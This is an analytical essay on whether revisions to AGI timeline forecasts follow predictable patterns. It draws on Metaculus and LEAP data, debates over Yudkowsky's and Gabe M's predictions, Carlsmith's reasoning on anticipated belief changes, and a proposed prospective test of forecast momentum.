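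| Signature | Evidence from AGI forecasts and nearer milestones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated revisions | Positive but imprecise slopes for Kokotajlo and Lifland; little momentum from day to day on Metaculus | Weakly present |
| Later reversal | Metaculus lengthened its dates in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, but never returned to the dates of early 2022 | Absent for the main shift |
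| Narrowing spread | Experts and superforecasters on LEAP moved closer together | Present, with an unknown cause |
| Excessive response to others | Lifland lists other people's views among his reasons for two revisions | Untested |
| Positive errors | AI beat the forecasts of broad panels, but not those of company leaders | Present on average |
| Errors related to revisions | One usable comparison, around o3, and it points to overreaction | Mostly untested |
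| Lag in the published average | Metaculus keeps old entries in its average | Present, but of unknown size |

Hype fits the record worst. If enthusiasm caused the large shortening of timelines in 2022 and early 2023, the forecast dates should have moved later again once it faded. But Metaculus's median for general AI has stayed between 2030 and 2033 in every reading since March 2023. Hype would also leave no reversal, however, if enthusiasm moved the forecasts before the evidence justified it and AI then progressed fast enough to make the new dates reasonable.

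Underreaction fits the evidence better, especially for the panels that kept forecasting close to the pre-2024 trend. But a mistaken starting belief followed by correct updating would produce most of the same patterns. To tell the two apart, the same people need to forecast the same milestone at least twice before it resolves. LEAP has begun to repeat questions, and questions about benchmarks would resolve within a year or two.

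Herding is the least tested of the three. On LEAP's question about AI's importance in 2040, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17 in nine months. The superforecasters ended at 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had been in the summer of 2025. Their averages can't show whether they followed the experts, reacted more slowly to the same news, or started from a different belief and learned from the same evidence.

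The Forecasting Research Institute could test for herding by showing a random half of its panelists, but not the other half, the earlier group medians before they answer. Any difference between the halves would be the effect of seeing other people's forecasts. Some of that effect would be sensible, because a median contains information that no single panelist has. It would count as herding only if the panelists who saw the medians gave them too much weight, which the institute could check on questions that resolve soon.

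## Predicting the next revision in advance

All the tests so far used revisions that had already happened, so the tester knew roughly how a series had moved before choosing how to test it. Anyone who thinks AGI forecasts drift predictably can avoid this by writing down a prediction of the next revision before it happens.

### The line drawn in 2023

In March 2023, Metaculus's median for general AI was about 2033. Gabe M, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, plotted the medians since 2020 and fitted a straight line to them, which fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. Gabe M extended the line and found that the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025.

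Another commenter, gwern, objected that a single line fitted the medians badly because they had drifted later through 2021 and then dropped suddenly. Gabe M then refitted the line using only the forecasts from 2022 onward. The new line fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on October 31, 2023. A new download of the Metaculus data had changed the first arrival date by only four months, but starting the record in 2022 moved it by almost two years.

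Metaculus did not resolve the question on either date. The table compares the lines with the later medians. One of those medians, January 2032, comes from a December 2024 copy of the Metaculus page.

| Date | Line from 2020 | Line from 2022 | No change since March 2023 | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 2038 | 2029 | 2033 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | 2030 | Already past | 2033 | January 2032 |
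| February 2025 | 2029 | Already past | 2033 | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | Already past | Already past | 2033 | June 2033 |

If the first line's last prediction counts as October 2025, its average error was 4.2 years. Someone who assumed the median would stay at 2033 would have had an average error of 1.3 years. The line was closer only in February 2025.

The median did eventually move earlier, and by November 2026 it was 15 April 2030. It had moved about nine months earlier per year since March 2023, roughly a seventh of the rate Gabe M had extrapolated.

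This is good evidence against a steady trend, but momentum normally fades. Extending a straight line means assuming that every revision will be as large as the last. If each revision instead leads on average to another one 40% as large, a fall of ten years leads to further falls of 4, 1.6 and 0.6 years, and so on, for a total of 6.7 more years. The general median had fallen by about ten years in the six months before March 2023, so even momentum that faded this way every half-year would have brought it to about 2027 by the end of 2024. It fell by only one year. A forecast made in March 2023 that assumed this momentum would therefore have been too early, though one episode can't rule out momentum in general.

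### Whether predicting a fall deserves credit

Yudkowsky had suggested a similar test a year earlier. When he called Metaculus predictable in April 2022, he also wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of its own forecast in three years would be saner.

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, won't say when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to publish their predictions beforehand, word them so that people would agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said only that his behavior seemed to reveal a median AGI date well before 2050.

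Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He agreed that Yudkowsky had hardly any track record, and thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. But he thought the Metaculus forecast should have changed before DeepMind released Gato, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that someone can think one Metaculus estimate is wrong without claiming to be a better forecaster in general. He agreed that it was fair to ask Yudkowsky for a full distribution, since readers would then know how much credit to give him. Since Yudkowsky hadn't given one, Bensinger treated the fall in the median as weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. Jotto999 replied that the distribution didn't have to be narrow, because if it was even slightly earlier than the community's,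 people could eventually score the two against each other.

A correct prediction of the next revision is weak evidence of foresight because the series is so volatile. The commenter who gave an 80% chance of a five-year fall within three years and an 85% chance of a five-year rise was making this point. Suppose the median follows a random walk without drift, and its annual changes have a standard deviation of ten years, which is less than its actual volatility between 2020 and 2023. At some point in the next three years, it would have a 77% chance of being at least five years earlier than it is now, and the same chance of being at least five years later. If a forecaster has a 20% chance of having real foresight, and forecasters with foresight would predict a fall correctly 95% of the time, a correct prediction should raise that chance to only 24%.

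Naming a date makes the prediction more informative. A median that follows the same random walk has only a 39% chance of being at least five years earlier exactly three years from now. If someone with foresight would get this right 90% of the time, a correct prediction should raise the probability that they have foresight from 20% to 37%. Yudkowsky would probably have been right if he had predicted this, because the weak question's median went from 2036 in April 2022 to May 2027 in July 2025. But he didn't make that prediction, and anyone whose timelines were shorter than Metaculus's would have expected the median to fall.

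The commenter also conceded that some changes in the Metaculus median are predictable even on average, because its forecasters are mostly unpaid and can't keep every forecast up to date. On this view, Yudkowsky could have been right that Metaculus was predictable without being a better forecaster than its users.

### Acting on an expected change of mind

Forecasters can also ask whether their own next revision is predictable. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described people, including himself, who had expected AI to improve but still became more worried when they used the improved models. He was writing about existential risk from AI, but his argument applies equally to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

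Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist when Carlsmith wrote, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But people find it hard to imagine how a future model will affect them. The same person might guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so give 18% today. If it would really raise their estimate to 50%, someone else can exploit the mistake. The person would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, but they will value it at $50.

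A forecaster doesn't need to list every scenario to find such a mistake. The limit on how often a low probability can make a long climb also works in reverse. If there is a chance c that they will later give a probability of q or more, their probability today must be at least

c × q

A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of later giving an event a probability of 30% or more should give it at least 15% now. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, but thinks they will more likely than not say 30% after the next big model release, should already be above 15%.

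Carlsmith applies this to people who won't take AI risk seriously until a leading journal publishes the case for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next few years, and it would raise their estimate of the risk above 1%, they can't consistently put the risk below 0.1% today.

The same rule limits falls, but the forecaster has to apply it to the probability that the event *won't* happen. The chance of falling from p to q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). A reader of the essay was puzzled that falls don't seem to follow the rule. For example, someone at 10% can have a 60% chance of dropping to 5%, provided that they otherwise rise to 17.5%. This is within the limit, which is about 95% in this case. A low probability can therefore have a high chance of halving, but it has at most an even chance of doubling.

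A rational forecaster can still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. Passengers on a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall will be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell them so. They should expect to see no sign and raise their estimate, but only to 10%. If they jump to 50% when there is no sign, they either learned something else on the way or had the wrong estimate at the start.

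### "Just update all the way"

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a counterexample to the stronger advice, offered by some people, that forecasters who notice a trend in their own beliefs should jump to the end of it. Suppose that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will first work out how to make it safe. As in the earlier examples of skewed forecasts, the estimated probability of catastrophe should rise slowly for as long as nobody finds a solution and fall sharply if somebody does, so jumping to the end of the trend would be a mistake.

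The forecaster from the chapter on statistical tests, whose probability of AGI by 2035 rose from 0.20 to 0.48 in four equal steps, could have been in this position. Extending the trend by another four steps gives 0.76. If 0.48 was the right probability, moving to 0.76 would add 0.28², or about 0.08, to the expected squared error, an increase of about a third.

A commenter on the post pointed out that nobody knows where "all the way" is until the revisions stop. Gabe M's two lines had the same problem.

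A trend can also mean that the forecaster has already gone too far. Another commenter described someone who keeps hearing that other people have become convinced of a claim, without learning why. Suppose they start at 10%, and one technical report justifies a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise them to 25%. Ten people read the report and announce that it convinced them. If the listener treats each announcement as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5, they reach 46% after five announcements and 86% after ten. Extrapolating the trend after five announcements would move them higher, but they should go back to 25%.

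The advice is sound when a belief depends on a single obstacle. If someone's only reason for expecting AGI to arrive late is that AI can't do original mathematics, and AI then proves a famous open conjecture, they should drop that reason completely. Lowering their confidence in it by a few points after each new proof would be too slow.

Sometimes the earlier evidence was also less convincing at the time than it looks now. A commenter on the 2023 Metaculus thread argued that most people couldn't tell AGI news from cryptocurrency scams until they had used the models themselves. This justifies delaying part of the revision, but not all of it. Someone who saw a 60% chance that the models would live up to the claims, and who would then put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 40%, should already have put that probability at 24% or more.

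### A test to run forward

A prospective test asks each forecaster two questions on the same day:

1. What is the probability of AGI by the end of 2035?
2. If AGI has not arrived a year from now, what probability do you expect to give then, on average?

A year later, the tester asks the first question again and scores the old answer to the second question by its squared error against the new one. The tester uses squared error because the best answer is then the average of the forecaster's possible future answers. With absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which can differ from today's probability even if the forecaster is rational.

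The tester then compares the second answer with two simple rules. The no-change rule uses today's probability, corrected for another year without AGI. The momentum rule adds a fixed share of the last revision.

For example, suppose that last December a forecaster gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and this December they give 40%. They think there is a 3% chance that AGI will arrive in the next year, and expect to answer 45% next December if it doesn't. The no-change rule gives (40 − 3)/(100 − 3), or 38%. The momentum rule, with a slope of 0.4, adds 0.4 times last year's ten-point rise, which brings the forecast to 42%.

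| Prediction | Value | Squared error if the new answer is 43% | Squared error if the new answer is 25% | Average for a rational forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 24 | 173 | 64 |
| Momentum | 42% | 1 | 294 | 80 |
| Forecaster's own | 45% | 4 | 400 | 111 |

The last column assumes that the new answer is either 43% or 25%. It must be 43% about 73% of the time for the average to be 38%. The momentum rule is therefore closer in almost three years out of four, even though its average error is larger. A tester who only counts which rule was closer more often would find momentum even in a perfectly rational forecaster.

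The forecaster's two answers also conflict before the year starts. If they really expect to say 45%, their probability today is too low. They may instead have given their most likely future answer and overlooked the chance of a large fall. To check, the tester can ask for a few possible future answers with a probability for each, and calculate the weighted average.

One question can't settle anything. Suppose revisions typically differ from the no-change rule by ten points, and the momentum rule correctly adds or subtracts four points each time. For each question, the momentum rule reduces the squared error by

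2 × predicted shift × actual revision − predicted shift²

A significant result with 80% power would take about 196 independent questions. The tester can cut this to 49 by averaging only the product of the predicted shift and the actual revision. That average should be zero if nobody could have predicted the revisions. Most of the questions have to be about events other than AGI, preferably including some outside AI.

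Before the first round, the tester should publish:

- the exact questions, deadlines and survey dates
- the momentum slope, chosen by judgment or from older data
- the test statistic and the allowance for news that affects several questions
- the treatment of people who drop out and questions that resolve early

The tester should also ask the first question twice, about a week apart, and use one answer as the end of the last revision and the other as the start of the next. If a single answer were used for both, a careless one would affect both revisions and hide momentum.

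Forecasters can also skew the test, deliberately or not, by giving next year the answer they predicted this year. Including questions that resolve soon after the second round would discourage this, because the new probabilities would be scored too. The tester should keep everyone's second answers secret until the end, since people might otherwise shift their own answers toward them. On Metaculus, one user has listed "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" among the factors that make the AGI date more uncertain.

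A version that predicts the Metaculus community forecast avoids most of the cheating, because no single user controls that forecast. In October 2026, it gave about a 44% chance of general AI by 4 April 2030. Its lower quartile was March 2028, which implies about a 17% chance of arrival by October 2027. If the question is still open then, the no-change rule predicts that the forecast will give a 33% chance for the same 2030 date. Over the previous year, the probability had finished a total of 17 points above its benchmarks, so a momentum slope of 0.4 raises the prediction to 40%. Anyone registering this test now would need to recalculate both predictions from the latest distribution, because the chance had risen to almost 50% by November.

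AI forecasters make the larger version practical. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but an AI system can answer hundreds of questions in each round. The tester would have to use the same model in both rounds and change only the information it receives, so that a change of model isn't mistaken for a revision. AI forecasters could also predict how the human panel will revise. If the AI predictions consistently beat the no-change rule using only public information, the humans' revisions were predictable, even if the momentum rule failed.

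Alexander cautions that nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do on less traditional questions. Questions about someone's future beliefs are probably among these, so if AI forecasters failed to predict the revisions, that would be only weak evidence that the revisions were unpredictable.

### Correcting a record that drifts

A forecaster who finds drift in their own record should look for its cause before changing any numbers. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused the article of repeating the hype of AI company leaders, but progress turned out to be faster than it predicted. By the end of 2025, Todd had already corrected the two habits behind his errors. If he now also moved every forecast toward faster progress, he would correct the same mistakes twice.

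If the cause remains unclear, the forecaster can apply part of the estimated drift. Correcting for all of it removes the real drift but adds the error in the estimate, so it helps on average only when the real drift is larger than the standard error. If s is the standard error and τ is the typical size of real drift among similar forecasters, the best share to apply is roughly

τ² / (τ² + s²)

For the Metaculus general question, the three revisions since February 2025 exceeded their benchmarks by an average of two points, with a standard error of seven. If real drift is typically about three points, the best correction to the next forecast is 9/58 (16%) of that average, or about a third of a point. Applying the full two points would probably make the forecast worse.

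Forecasters don't need to correct for drift, even when it is well measured, if the later forecasts are unsound. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows that once they board a plane, they will think a crash is much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate before the flight. But Carlsmith also warns against trusting your future self only when they agree with you.

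The forecaster also shouldn't hold back a revision to make their record look more consistent. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and soon afterward he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have given such a revision less than a 50% chance in 2021. He thinks he may have been wrong then, and that in such cases it is best to say "oops" and give the new number. Someone who now believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 should say 40%, even if they said 15% last year.
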